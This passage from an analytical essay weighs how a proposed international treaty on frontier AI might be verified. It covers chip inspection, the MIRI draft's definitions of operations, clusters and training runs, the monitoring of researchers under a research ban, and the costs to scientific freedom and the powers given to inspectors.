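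This optimism depends on preparation. Baker wants researchers to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and he wants governments to set up a limited system in the meantime that they can expand when they have the political will. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. American and Soviet inspectors checked medium-range missiles before long-range ones, where more was at stake. Baker's advice is sensible, but the chip technology was still immature more than two years after his report.

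Panda and McKeon warn that writers on AI often confuse the IAEA's checks on civilian industry with arms control treaties, which let countries check one another's weapons or tests. The difference matters because a government can help inspectors catch a company that diverts chips to a forbidden training run, but it may also be hiding a project of its own. They also advise against planning for every worst case, and think politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has.

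The MIRI draft shows why a treaty's definitions and mechanics are troublesome but critical. Chips can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half an operation, a developer could do twice as many without exceeding the limit, so the draft uses whichever count is higher. The draft also has to define when separate chips form a cluster. Otherwise an owner could avoid the limit by putting 15 chips in each of several buildings and linking them with fast cables.

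The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights. One remaining gap is that this definition does not clearly count the computation an older model uses to write training material for a new one, which can be a large part of the work. The technical body could change the definition, but a government accused of cheating would rely on the old wording, much as the Reagan administration relied on one word in the ABM Treaty.

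### Could anyone check a ban on research?

Inspectors can count chips, but algorithmic research is harder to monitor because a better algorithm may begin as a few lines on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring the researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. Under their proposal, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors who approve medium-sized training runs would also look for unfamiliar techniques, which would be evidence of forbidden work.

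These checks could probably detect a large programme, or stop a company from openly building on forbidden results. A small group would be hard to find. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A team could test ideas on 16 unregistered chips, which can do 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues concede that research outside today's methods might need only a few people and common hardware.

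A ban that missed some work could still be useful. Most researchers obey the law and want to publish, so stopping funding and publication would slow the field even if nobody caught the secret projects. If a ban cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, a given capability would take more than 11 years, instead of four, to become a hundred times cheaper. That would be a large gain, but neither the United States nor China would have much assurance about what the other was doing in secret.

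It would also be hard to judge which research the ban covers. The draft protects research on specific applications, and a reviewer in 2017 might reasonably have allowed the transformer project because its inventors were working mainly on machine translation. Nearly every general-purpose model since has been based on the transformer. To prevent the next such discovery, the technical body would have to restrict a good deal of ordinary applied research.

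### Scientific freedom and the power of inspectors

A ban on teaching and publishing ideas is a serious restriction on scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that limits on chips cannot last while algorithms keep improving, and that governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under American law since 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this rule is constitutional.

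Scher and colleagues also cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept limits. But that pause was voluntary and short, while MIRI's ban could last for decades and would cover methods that many harmless projects use. Whether the ban is justified depends on how great the danger is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Someone who believed the risk was that high could reasonably accept the ban, while someone who thought the risk speculative would expect the ban to do large and certain harm for little benefit.

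Inspectors would also gain considerable power. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately widen the definition of restricted research for 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. The United States and China would receive all the information the body collected. Other countries would have to open their data centres but would have no vote unless the Executive Council admitted them.

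Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a handful of people at one company might control a superintelligence. They point to safeguards such as shared control and narrow legal powers, and their draft bars inspectors from removing data from training sites. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. If it is far off, the treaty would create powers to watch researchers years before those powers were needed. The American and Chinese vetoes would do little to protect anyone both governments wanted to watch.
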